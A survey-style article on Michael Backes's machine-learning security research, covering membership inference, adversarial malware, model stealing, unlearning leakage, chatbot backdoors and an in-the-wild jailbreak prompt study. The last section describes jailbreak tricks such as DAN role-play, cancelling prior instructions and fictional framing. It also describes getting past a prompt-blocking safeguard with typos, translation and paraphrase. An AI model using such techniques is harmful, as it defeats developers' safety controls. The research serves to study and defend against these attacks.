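# Michael Backes on machine learning security and in-the-wild jailbreak prompts

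## From cryptographic proofs to machine learning, 2002 to 2018

Michael Backes (born 1978) is a German computer scientist who works on information security and privacy. He started out as a cryptographer, became the founding director of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, and led it until September 2026. Many official biographies, including CISPA's own, still list him as its chief executive. Since about 2016, a growing share of his papers has dealt with attacks on machine learning, including prompts that get chatbots to break their safety rules.

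A trained model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Given enough Android apps that experts have labelled malicious or harmless, it adjusts its internal numbers until it can sort new apps too. Such a model usually outputs a probability for each possible label, called a confidence score, such as 92% malicious and 8% harmless. Someone who can send queries to the model and see its outputs, but not its internal numbers, has black-box access. Most customers of an online AI service have this kind of access.

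Two attacks come up throughout Backes's work. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the data behind a statistic or a trained model. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. The later papers are about language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore hold a conversation. Developers give these models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt is text written to make the model answer such requests anyway.

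### The route from cryptography

Backes earned two diplomas and a doctorate at Saarland University between 1998 and 2002, according to Academia Europaea's *Michael Backes*. His thesis, *Cryptographically Sound Analysis of Security Protocols*, dealt with a gap between two ways of proving a protocol secure. Some researchers assumed encryption was unbreakable, which kept the proofs simple enough for a computer to check. Cryptographers worked with real ciphers, which an attacker can break with a tiny probability or a vast amount of computing, and they mostly wrote their proofs by hand. A proof that assumes unbreakable encryption is of little use unless it also holds for real ciphers, and an analysis that meets this condition is called cryptographically sound.

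He spent the next three years at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, and in 2005 IBM gave him an award for linking formal verification and cryptography. That year he returned to Saarland University as a professor.

His largest grant was a European Research Council Synergy Grant, which he shared with Peter Druschel and Rupak Majumdar of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) and Gerhard Weikum of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Their project, imPACT, received €9,257,000 and ran from February 2015 to July 2022, according to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. They aimed to find out how an internet service could provide privacy, accountability, compliance and trust (the PACT in the project's name) together. They started from the observation that older security models assume trusted infrastructure and clear policies, while people's data now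 sits on third-party platforms.

CISPA grew over the same years. It began in 2011 as a centre at Saarland University, with federal project money and Backes as its scientific director. On January 1, 2019 it became the 19th member centre of the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation. Helmholtz reported that CISPA had some 200 researchers at the time and expected it to have up to 800 employees by 2026. By September 2025 the target was at least 1,000, according to CISPA's *Cutting-edge research for a secure digital future* (2025). The centre's two shareholders are the Federal Republic and the state of Saarland, and its 2025 accounts show that it gets most of its funding from their grants. In June 2026 the two governments agreed to add about €45 million a year from 2029 or 2030, as Klöckner (2026) reported for CISPA in *Major funding decision*.

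Backes seems to have moved gradually from cryptography to machine learning, by way of medical data. In an interview for Helmholtz's *We research every aspect of information security*, he described the problem of thousands of people giving their data to medical studies, and the need to make sure that nobody can use it to find out "who has what illness". Encryption only partly solves this problem, because a medical study has to publish some results, and those may reveal information about the participants. A trained model carries the same risk, since it also condenses many people's data into something that strangers can use.

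### Finding a patient in a published average

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* that individuals can be identified in pooled DNA data, which geneticists had long assumed hid them. At each of hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs, they checked whether a person's variant lay closer to the frequency in the mixture or to the frequency in a reference population. A single place provides almost no information, but together they clearly showed whether the person's DNA was in the mixture, even if that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The US National Institutes of Health responded by putting the summary results of genetic studies behind access controls. It loosened the rule ten years later and explained the change in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*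 (2018).

In *Membership Privacy in MicroRNA-based Studies* (October 2016), Backes, Berrang and colleagues tried the same idea on microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. MicroRNA levels change with a person's current illnesses, so they are more revealing than a genome, which mostly indicates the risk of future disease. It was not obvious that the attack would work on microRNAs, because scientists knew of only about 5,000 in humans, compared with tens of millions of variable places in the genome, and the measurements are noisier.

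The attacker starts with the victim's own microRNA profile. A blood sample and a few hundred dollars would buy one at the time, and a break-in at a hospital's server might yield many. The attacker also has the average levels that a medical study published, which researchers routinely print when they look for links between microRNAs and a disease. Finally, the attacker needs average levels in the general population and can estimate them from public databases. For each microRNA the attacker computes

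D = |x − μ| − |x − μ̂|

where x is the victim's level, μ is the population average and μ̂ is the study's average. Say that a microRNA averages 100 in the population and 110 in the study, and the victim's level is 150. The victim is 50 away from the population and 40 away from the study, so D is 10. That is weak evidence of membership, because anyone who took part pulled the study's averages slightly towards their own levels. The attacker combines D over hundreds of microRNAs and declares the victim a participant if the result passes a threshold. If everyone in the study had stomach cancer, the attacker has just learned a diagnosis.

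Backes and colleagues also built a stronger version, a likelihood-ratio test. It treats each microRNA as following a bell curve and calculates how much more probable the victim's profile is under the study's curves than under the population's. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, shows that no other test identifies more participants at the same rate of false alarms if the assumptions about the data hold.

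They tested both versions on public profiles of 1,049 people, of whom 94 were healthy and the rest had one of 19 diseases. They dropped the barely active microRNAs, which left 466 per person. They then treated each disease group as if it were a published study and checked all 1,049 people against its averages.

The 13 people with stomach tumours were the most exposed of the groups whose results they plotted. The attack found ten of them (77%) while wrongly flagging about nine of the other 1,036 people (0.9%), so roughly half of the people it flagged were not in the group. It found all 13 at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The attack gives strong evidence to someone who already suspects that a particular person was in the group, but using it to screen a whole city would produce mostly false alarms.

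Larger groups gave more protection. Among 124 patients with Wilms tumour, a kidney cancer, the attack found about 60% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. When the researchers drew 124 people at random, it found only about 25%. They attributed the difference to disease, which moves the patients' averages away from the population's.

That explanation also points to a weakness in the experiment. Every stomach-tumour patient in the data belonged to the stomach-tumour group, so nobody with the disease was outside the "study". A high score may therefore partly reflect having the disease rather than taking part. The random groups don't have this problem, and the attack still beat chance on them, though by less.

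The paper also gives a formula for how well the stronger attack should work in theory:

z(α) + z(1−β) ≈ √(2m) / n

Here m is the number of published microRNA averages, n is the number of participants, α is the false-positive rate and β is the share of participants that the attack finds. The function z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. To keep the same success against a study twice as large, an attacker needs four times as many microRNAs, whereas with genomic data twice as many variants would be enough. But the formula underestimates the attack's success against real patient groups. With 466 microRNAs, 124 people and a false-positive rate of 10%, it predicts that the attack finds about 15% of participants, a quarter of the share it found among the Wilms tumour patients.

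Backes and colleagues tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. The first was differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published averages so that no single person's data can change the output much. A parameter, ε, sets the strength, and smaller values mean more noise. Blocking the attack completely required an ε below 10. Even at 10, the noise for the 13 stomach-tumour patients was on average about as large as the averages themselves, which makes them useless for research. For 65 prostate-cancer patients, the noise was only around 10% of the averages. The second defence, publishing fewer averages, barely helped, because the stronger attack worked almost as well with 50 microRNAs as with all 466. Backes and colleagues advised publishing summary statistics only for groups of at least a couple of hundred people, and adding a little noise if necessary.

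### Malware that gets past a detector by adding features

The same year, Backes worked on a different attack with Kathrin Grosse of CISPA, Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University and others. Researchers already knew that slight changes to pixels could fool image classifiers. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) asked in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* whether a similar attack works against a malware detector, where a mistake does more harm and the attacker has less freedom.

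They trained their own detectors on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps that includes 5,560 malicious ones. The detectors classify an app using 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks to use the camera or calls a certain system function. Unlike the brightness of a pixel, these features can't be changed by a small amount. The app also has to keep working after the change. Removing a feature could mean deleting code or a permission that the malware depends on, but adding a declaration that nothing uses doesn't stop the app from working. So the attack only adds features, and only in the manifest, the file that lists an Android app's components and the permissions it requests.

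At each step, the attacker calculates which missing feature would push the detector's output furthest towards "harmless" and adds it. The attack stops when the detector classifies the app as harmless or after 20 additions, a small number given that the malicious apps had 62 features on average.

Grosse and colleagues summed up the result as 60% to 80% of previously detected malicious apps getting past the detector, though the full range was 35% to 84% depending on the network's design. *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (2017), the version published a year later, gives a single figure of 63%. The results are limited as evidence about real antivirus products for two reasons. The attacker needs to know the detector's internals, although the paper cites other work in which an attacker with black-box access trains a substitute model and attacks that instead. The team also attacked a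 detector it had built itself, because it knew of no mature public one that used neural networks.

The defences did worse than one might have hoped:

- Giving the detector fewer features to look at mostly backfired. In the worst case the attack's success rose from about 62% to 99%, because each remaining feature carried more weight.
- Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's confidence scores, brought success down to around 40%. The new network also missed more ordinary malware. On images, the same method had cut the rate to about 5%.
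- Retraining on adversarial examples moved the rate from 73% to 67% in one setting and from 69% to 68% in another. With too many such examples it climbed to 79%.

The team called distillation and retraining promising. That seems fair for distillation, but retraining produced a drop of only one to six points, which is too small to be much of a defence.

### Who did the work

These papers were collaborative. Backes is listed first on the microRNA study, but its authors are in alphabetical order. Pascal Berrang, whose doctorate Backes supervised, set out who did what in *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks in Biomedical Data* (2017). By his account, Mathias Humbert had the idea, Berrang and Humbert designed the attack, Berrang programmed and evaluated it, and Praveen Manoharan did most of the theoretical comparison of the noise-based defences. Grosse is the first of five authors on the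 malware paper, and Backes is the fourth. Backes's main contribution was the group itself, and Academia Europaea counts 27 former members who went on to faculty positions.

The medical work continued with a changing group of researchers. In *Membership Inference Against DNA Methylation Databases*, Hagestedt, Humbert and colleagues extended it to chemical marks on DNA. Inken Hagestedt was then a doctoral student at CISPA, where Berrang still worked, while Humbert had moved to the Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. Yang Zhang, not Backes, is listed last on the paper, a position that often goes to the senior researcher in charge. Zhang had already done much of the programming for one of Berrang's later papers, and Hagestedt credits Zhang with choosing the final project of the thesis. He later led much of the machine-learning research with Backes. *Membership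 Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) cites both the microRNA study and ML-Leaks, the 2018 paper in which Ahmed Salem, Zhang, Backes and others turned from published averages to trained models.

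## What a trained model reveals, and how it can be subverted, 2018 to 2024

The attack from the microRNA study relies on published averages, so it does not work when a hospital only lets strangers query a model trained on patient records. But the model's confidence scores can also reveal whether a person's record was in the data, because models tend to be more certain about records they were trained on than about new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) were the first to use this difference in a membership inference attack on trained models, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

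The attacker doesn't know how members' scores differ from everyone else's, because the target's training data is secret. Shokri and colleagues got around this with shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker chose the shadow models' training data, so they know which records were in it and can train an attack model to tell members' scores from non-members' scores. The attack had a median accuracy of 94%, compared with 50% for guessing, against a model of shopping habits that Google's commercial service had built from 10,000 records.

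The method was laborious because it required 10 to 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset, and a separate attack model for every label. The attacker also had to know the target model's design or use the same commercial service, and usually needed data similar to the target's training data.

### ML-Leaks: the same attack with fewer requirements

Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, dropped these requirements one after another. They used eight datasets: handwritten digits, faces, newsgroup posts, shopping records, location check-ins, census records, and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10 and 100 labels. They reported precision (the share of flagged records that really were members) and recall (the share of members that the attack flagged). Half the records in each test were members, so random guessing would have a precision of 50%.

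They first used one shadow model and one attack model. The attacker splits their own data in two, trains the shadow model on one half, and queries it with both halves. The attack model gets only the three highest confidence scores for each record. On CIFAR-100, this attack reached 95% precision and 95% recall, compared with 95% and 94% for the original method, which used ten shadow models and 100 attack models. Against Google's service, the simpler attack reached 90% precision and 89% recall on shopping records.

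Next, they trained the shadow model on unrelated data. A shadow model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic was good enough to attack a CIFAR-100 image classifier with 94% precision and 93% recall. This worked because the attack model's only input is three scores, and it learns which patterns of scores are typical of a model's training data. The attack failed for some pairs of datasets, where the scores of members and non-members overlapped too much.

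The final attack uses no shadow model. The attacker looks only at the model's highest confidence score and judges that a record was in the training data if that score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker queries the model with random noise, which was certainly not in the training data.

Suppose the target classifies animal photos. The attacker sends it 1,000 images of noise, and 100 of them get a top score above 80%, so the attacker sets the threshold at 80%. The attacker then counts a photo rated 97% fox, 2% wolf and 1% dog as a member, but not one rated 62% fox, 30% wolf and 8% dog. If 80 of 100 members and 20 of 100 non-members pass, precision and recall are both 80%.

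In the experiments, the threshold attack did only slightly worse than the other two attacks on most datasets, mainly in precision, but it did poorly on some, such as shopping records with ten labels.

The success of these attacks depended largely on overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. On the census records the gap was 2 percentage points, and the one-shadow attack did no better than guessing. The attacks worked best on CIFAR-100, where the gap was 78 points, but few companies would want to sell that model because it got only 22% of new images right.

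Both defences in *ML-Leaks* are meant to reduce overfitting. Dropout randomly removes half of a neural network's connections at each training step. On CIFAR-100 it cut the one-shadow attack to 61% precision and 60% recall, while the model's own accuracy fell from 22% to 21%. On more than half of the datasets the model became more accurate, rising from 72% to 83% on shopping records with 50 labels, for example. Dropout barely helped on the newsgroup posts. Model stacking, which also works for models that aren't neural networks, combines three models trained on separate parts of the data. It cut the attack's precision and recall on the newsgroup posts by 28%, but in several cases, including the shopping records, it left the model less accurate than dropout did.

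### Does the attack ever identify anyone?

The 80% precision in the fox example depends on half of the candidates being members. If the attacker has 10,000 candidates and only 100 are members, the same attack finds 80 of them but also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 4% of the flagged records are members. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that published results hid such false alarms.

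In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) took the objection further by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. They therefore proposed reporting how many members an attack finds when it may wrongly flag only a tiny share of non-members, such as 0.1%.

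They then reran earlier attacks by this standard, along with their own, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA). These are the results for CIFAR-10 models that were about 90% accurate on new images:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Confident guesses about unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
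| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack with the lowest average accuracy finds more members than the two above it. Among the 10,000 candidates described earlier, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about ten false alarms. At that rate, LiRA would find about eight of the 100 members, and the original shadow-model attack would probably find none.

LiRA does better because it tests each record separately. Almost any decent model gives a clear photo of a fox a high score, even if it wasn't trained on that photo, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the photo was in the training data. LiRA trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it, and fits a bell curve to the scores from each half. It then evaluates the target model's score with the same kind of likelihood-ratio test used in the microRNA study.

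Carlini and colleagues did not rerun the threshold attack from *ML-Leaks*, but it also applies one cut-off to all records. I would be wary of treating its results as more than evidence that overfitted models leak.

 

Greater confidence also requires more shadow models. Salem and colleagues had reduced the number to one or none, while LiRA used 256 for most of its tests.

### Language models

Training even one shadow model for a large language model takes a lot of computation, but Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The models had up to a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. LiRA beat guessing,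 but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models went through their training text only once, as is common in large training runs. For one small model, going through half as much text twice, instead of the full amount once, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

Attacks that need less compute seem to do worse, and some of their earlier successes came from flawed tests. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Because the two sets differ in content, a word-counting program that never queried the language model found 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *CheckMIABench* by taking a model partway through training on shuffled data and comparing text already used with text not yet used. None of the six attacks they tried had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models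 with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a higher average signal for members than for non-members at all five levels of text difficulty tested. But a difference in averages doesn't mean that an attacker can identify individual texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares 15 attacks and reports the share of members found at a fixed false-positive rate, but that rate is 5%, fifty times the 0.1% in the table above.

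### Four attacks on the same models

Membership inference is only one way to extract information from a model. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *ML-Doctor*, a study that Backes co-authored, compared it with three others:

- Model inversion reconstructs what the training data looked like, such as a typical face for a given label.
- Attribute inference uses a model's internal representation of a record to work out something unrelated to the model's task, such as a person's sex from a model that classifies race.
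- Model stealing trains a copy on the target's answers.

They trained five types of neural network on each of four image datasets, which made 20 target models. They also varied whether the attacker could see the model's internals and what data the attacker had.

Across the target models, membership inference tended to work better where model stealing worked worse, with a correlation of −0.821 between their success rates. When one type of network was trained on simple pictures of clothes, the stolen model gave the same answer as the original on 92.7% of test images. When it was trained on a more varied set of photos, agreement was only 52.4%. Models overfit more on varied photos, which makes it easier to infer which photos they were trained on, but harder for an attacker without the original training data to reproduce their behaviour. Reducing overfitting, the remedy in *ML-Leaks*, can therefore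 make a model easier to steal.

Liu and colleagues tested two defences. The first was differential privacy, this time with the noise added during training. It cut the accuracy of membership inference on celebrity photos from 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Attribute inference and model inversion fell only a little in most tests, and on the same celebrity photos the stolen copy agreed with the target model more often, 90% of the time instead of 80%. The protected models' own accuracy also fell, from 82% to about 70% at classifying race from faces and from 52% to 35% or less on the varied photos. Liu and colleagues wrote that the defence generally works without significant damage to the model, which is hard to reconcile with those losses in accuracy.

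Distillation, the second defence, reduced accuracy on the faces by about one percentage point. But in one test on the faces, it lowered membership inference only from 64% to 62%, and it did little against the other attacks.

### When deleting a record exposes it

European and Californian law gives people a right to have their data deleted. For a trained model, the most thorough way to comply is to retrain it without the deleted record, which researchers call machine unlearning. Chen, Zhang, Backes and colleagues (2020) found in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* that this can reveal the deleted record.

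The attacker needs a copy of the record and the model's outputs for it from before and after the deletion. If the model's top score for a patient's record was 95% last month and is 70% today, while its scores for similar records have hardly changed, the patient's data was probably in the training set and has since been deleted. The attacker learns to recognize such changes by training pairs of shadow models, one with a given record and one without it.

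On census data, an ordinary membership inference attack on a decision tree (a model that sorts records through a series of questions) had an AUC of 0.50. Comparing the versions of the tree from before and after a deletion raised the AUC to 0.88. The tree was barely overfitted, so a model that seems safe before a deletion may not be safe after it. The risk varies greatly with the type of model, though, and the AUC was only 0.51 for a small neural network on the same data.

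The main experiments also favored the attacker, with 5,000 training records and one deletion at a time. When the owner deleted 0.2% of the records at once, the attack's AUC against one model fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Splitting the data among several sub-models, so that the owner has to retrain only one of them, also weakened the attack. Publishing only the predicted label, without any scores, made the attack little better than guessing, but publishing just the top score hardly helped.

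Deletion may also affect people who never asked for it. Chen and colleagues found only a weak effect on the remaining records, with an AUC below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes an attack designed for those records, and reports that access to both versions of an image classifier leaks significantly more about them.

Adding data to a trained model can also leak information. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) used the change in a model's outputs to infer the label of a single newly added CIFAR-10 image with 96% accuracy. They could also roughly reconstruct the image.

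### Theft and subversion

Much of the group's other work is about stealing something valuable or private through a model's outputs. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020), He, Jia and colleagues attacked models that learn from networks, such as people and their friendships, and could tell whether two members were connected, with an AUC above 0.95 in several cases. *Can't Steal?* (2022) introduces Cont-Steal, an attack that copies image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Encoders were easier to copy than classifiers because those numbers contain more information than a classifier's confidence scores.

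Prompts can also be worth stealing, since some people sell the ones they use to generate images. The attack in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2023) infers the subject and style words of a prompt from the image it produced, and it beat three simpler methods. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) applies membership inference to the examples a developer places in a language model's prompt, rather than to the model's training data. Backes and others also studied how an attacker who gets into an ongoing chat could make the chatbot repeat what the user had written earlier.

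Other papers study how to change what a model does. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Planting one usually requires control over the training or its data. Customized chatbots removed that requirement, because anyone can make such a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing language model, and those instructions can include a hidden rule that a trigger word activates. The victim is the chatbot's user, unlike in the "Do Anything Now" study of jailbreak prompts, where the user tries to break the rules.

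In a related attack on encoders that learn from pictures and their captions, someone adds mismatched pairs to the training data, which can make the encoder connect a caption with the wrong kind of picture. Salem, Backes and Zhang described model hijacking, in which the attacker disguises the added data so that the model learns a second task without its owner noticing. The owner then pays to run a service for the attacker and might be held responsible for it.

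Backdoors also have legitimate uses. Chen and colleagues mention a proposal for people to plant one in their own data before handing it to a company. If the trigger still works after they ask for deletion, the company probably hasn't complied.

The group's main constructive proposal was MLCapsule, which Hanzlik, Zhang, Backes and others published in 2018. It runs a provider's model on the customer's computer, inside a protected part of the processor. The customer's data never leaves the machine, and the customer can't read the model's parameters. This protection doesn't stop attacks that need only the model's outputs, so the design adds separate defences against them.

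Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had trained themselves, often small and heavily overfitted ones. For SecurityNet, Backes and colleagues collected image classifiers that other people had put online, and tested model stealing, membership inference and backdoor detection on them. The results often differed considerably from those on the researchers' own models, so the success rates in the earlier papers are a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on a particular public model.

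## Jailbreak prompts collected from online communities, 2023 to 2026

Almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting prompts that got it to break its rules. The best known tells the chatbot to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who has no restrictions. Most early jailbreak research used fewer than 100 prompts from a single source or generated new ones with a program. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreak prompts in the wild, collected from places where users share them. Backes is one of the paper's five authors. The final version appeared in 2024.

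Shared prompts matter because anyone can copy one and use it straight away, without technical skill. Many automatic jailbreak methods also start from them.

### Collecting and sorting the prompts

Shen and colleagues gathered prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets.

| Source | Prompts collected | Jailbreak prompts |
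|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 12,763 | 509 |
| Public datasets | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Backes and his colleagues relied mostly on the people who posted the prompts to distinguish jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They usually counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its poster had tagged it "Jailbreak" or something similar, and they counted every prompt on a forum devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people separately labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925 (1 is complete agreement). This figure measures agreement among the three labellers, so it doesn't show how often the users' tags were right.

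Jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the collection, but this is not an estimate of how common they are among all prompts, because the researchers kept only posts tagged as jailbreaks from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Only 25 of the 3,930 prompts from the website AIPRM were jailbreaks.

Most of the people who shared jailbreak prompts seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for over 100 days. One Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days.

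Users copy and edit each other's prompts, so many of the 1,405 prompts are variants of the same text. The researchers measured how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another and linked any two whose similarity passed a threshold. They then used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. This produced 131 clusters of prompts, which they call "communities".

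Eleven clusters had at least nine prompts each. The oldest major cluster contains the original DAN prompt and its close variants, which give the chatbot a character to play and repeatedly state that the character has no rules. Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster combine several tricks, such as cancelling earlier instructions, claiming that an unrestricted mode is on, and ordering the model to make up an answer if it doesn't know one. Other clusters place the request in a fictional world, or ask for a normal answer followed by one that contradicts it. Many ordinary prompts also ask a chatbot to play a character, so a filter based on a prompt's general meaning would have trouble distinguishing them from jailbreak prompts.

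The large clusters lasted 208 days on average, compared with 42 days for the small ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that users spread the prompts that work and drop the rest. Their test only weakly supports this idea. GPT-3.5 answered 69% of forbidden questions with prompts from the large clusters and 64% with a random sample of prompts from the smaller clusters.

### What the collection misses

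Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September onwards, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a change in users' habits and reported it to FlowGPT, the website with the most jailbreaks.

The change may be narrower than it sounds, because FlowGPT was the only one of the three websites with any prompts in the data after June 2023. The later figures for "websites" therefore describe a single site. Three of the six Discord servers have no prompts in the data after September. Their members may have moved to FlowGPT or to channels that nobody was collecting from.

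Private sharing leaves a bigger gap, because a prompt that stays in a closed group never enters a collection like this one. Such a prompt is also harder for a chatbot's developer to find and block. The researchers found the Discord servers they studied through a public directory, and some members of those servers asked others not to repost prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Prompts from one cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

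### Testing the prompts on six models

The researchers took 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, ranging from malware and fraud to legal advice and political lobbying. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each scenario, which made 390, and the researchers reviewed them. They then picked five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters, including the earliest, the latest and the most typical. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked every question five times with every prompt:

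13 scenarios × 30 questions × 11 clusters × 5 prompts × 5 repeats = 107,250

They did this for each of six models. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model answered. For example, a response that explained what a botnet is without giving the steps to build one was supposed to count as a failed attack.

There were too many responses to read by hand, so the researchers had ChatGLM, an open-source language model, judge whether each one answered the question. On a sample of 400 responses, its judgments matched human labels 61% of the time with no examples in its prompt and 90% of the time with 15 labelled examples. ChatGLM was also one of the six models being tested, so some of the answers it judged were its own.

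| Model | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Best jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

Five prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

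Even without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the political lobbying questions and 80% of those asking for financial advice, although OpenAI's policy ruled out both uses. Jailbreak prompts lowered the rate for lobbying to 90%, partly because the model turned down tasks that didn't fit some of the characters the prompts gave it to play.

Including such questions hides much of the jailbreaks' effect. In six scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 15% of questions without a jailbreak. Across those six, the average jailbreak prompt raised the rate from about 9% to 60%, a much larger increase than the one in the table. Dolly, by contrast, answered nearly every question without a jailbreak, so jailbreaks could raise its rate only slightly.

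### Updates, paraphrases and filters

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version was about as vulnerable as the March one. Against the November version, the average success rate fell from 69% to 10%, and the best prompt's rate fell from almost 100% to 48%.

OpenAI seems to have achieved this by blocking known prompts. Without a jailbreak, the November version still answered 42% of the forbidden questions, about as many as before. With one of the blocked prompts attached, it refused even to work out 1 + 1. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard without announcing it.

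Small changes to the wording weakened that safeguard. When the researchers put typos in 5% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to 78%, and with typos in 10% it reached 86%. Translating prompts into Chinese and back, or having a language model rephrase them, also helped them get past the safeguard. But none of these methods raised the average success rate above 39%, so the safeguard still stopped many prompts that had worked in March.

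They also tested three external safeguards, which check a question or an answer separately from the model. OpenAI's moderation filter reduced the average success rate by 9 percentage points, OpenChatKit's by 3 and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails by 2. OpenAI's filter reduced the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 points. The researchers suspect that the filters miss responses that contain nothing explicit but still help someone do harm.

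### How much the success rates overstate

A response can answer a question and still be useless to an attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people rate 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts and compared their ratings with those of automatic graders. The worst grader, which only searched for phrases of refusal, scored the responses 0.48 points too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own grader has a language model rate how specific and how convincing each response is, again from 0 to 1, and computes

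score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that sounds fully convincing but is only half as specific as it could be scores 0.75. Its average error was 0.01 points.

Souly and colleagues also criticised *Do Anything Now* directly. One of its questions asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms, so nobody could answer it. They objected to its yes-or-no scoring, which treats a vague answer the same as a detailed one. They were right not to group *Do Anything Now* with studies that count anything short of a refusal as a success, because it used ChatGLM to judge whether the response answered the question.

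In the check on 400 responses, about 91% of those ChatGLM accepted as answers really were answers, and it found 92% of the real answers. These two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the overall success rate in the sample would have been about right. Individual results are less certain, since these figures imply that ChatGLM wrongly accepted roughly 14% of the responses that didn't answer the question. It probably made fewer mistakes with flat refusals, as it gave GPT-3.5 a success rate below 1% on fraud questions asked without a jailbreak.

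The ChatGLM evaluation didn't measure the quality of the answers, which jailbreaks can reduce. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training. That model answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also added the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. This seems especially relevant to prompts that tell a model to make things up.

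The models could still be jailbroken. When Souly and colleagues kept only the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1.

### A second study of shared prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from many of the same places, tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and had people judge the responses. They counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, a looser standard than ChatGLM's. Yet their five categories of prompt had success rates of 20% to 29%, compared with the 56% to 69% that Shen and colleagues found on the same three model families.

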